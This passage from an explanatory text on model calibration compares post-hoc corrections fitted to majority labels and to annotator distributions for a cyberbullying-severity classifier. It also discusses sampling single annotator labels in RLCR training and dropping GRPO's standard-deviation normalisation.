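Correcting a model with majority labels can still make its confidence more accurate. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied a classifier that rates the severity of cyberbullying, a task closer to value judgment because people disagree about it and the labels have an order. By one measure, the uncorrected classifier's distance from the annotators' shares was 0.294. A correction fitted only to majority labels reduced this to 0.164, and one fitted to the annotators' distributions reduced it to 0.144. Training on labels softened by a fixed amount, without any later correction, achieved only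 0.271. The classifier was probably so overconfident at first that even a correction fitted to the wrong target brought it closer to the annotators' shares.

Matching annotators may not require many labels per item. Tao and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked as well with one randomly chosen annotator's label per item as with the full distribution of labels. A developer with several annotations per sentence could do the same in RLCR by drawing one at random each time the sentence comes up in training, instead of taking a vote. The best confidence for answer A to the wedding sentence would then be 45%. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Damani and colleagues did, would also be wise, because Tan and colleagues warn that it biases a model's confidence.
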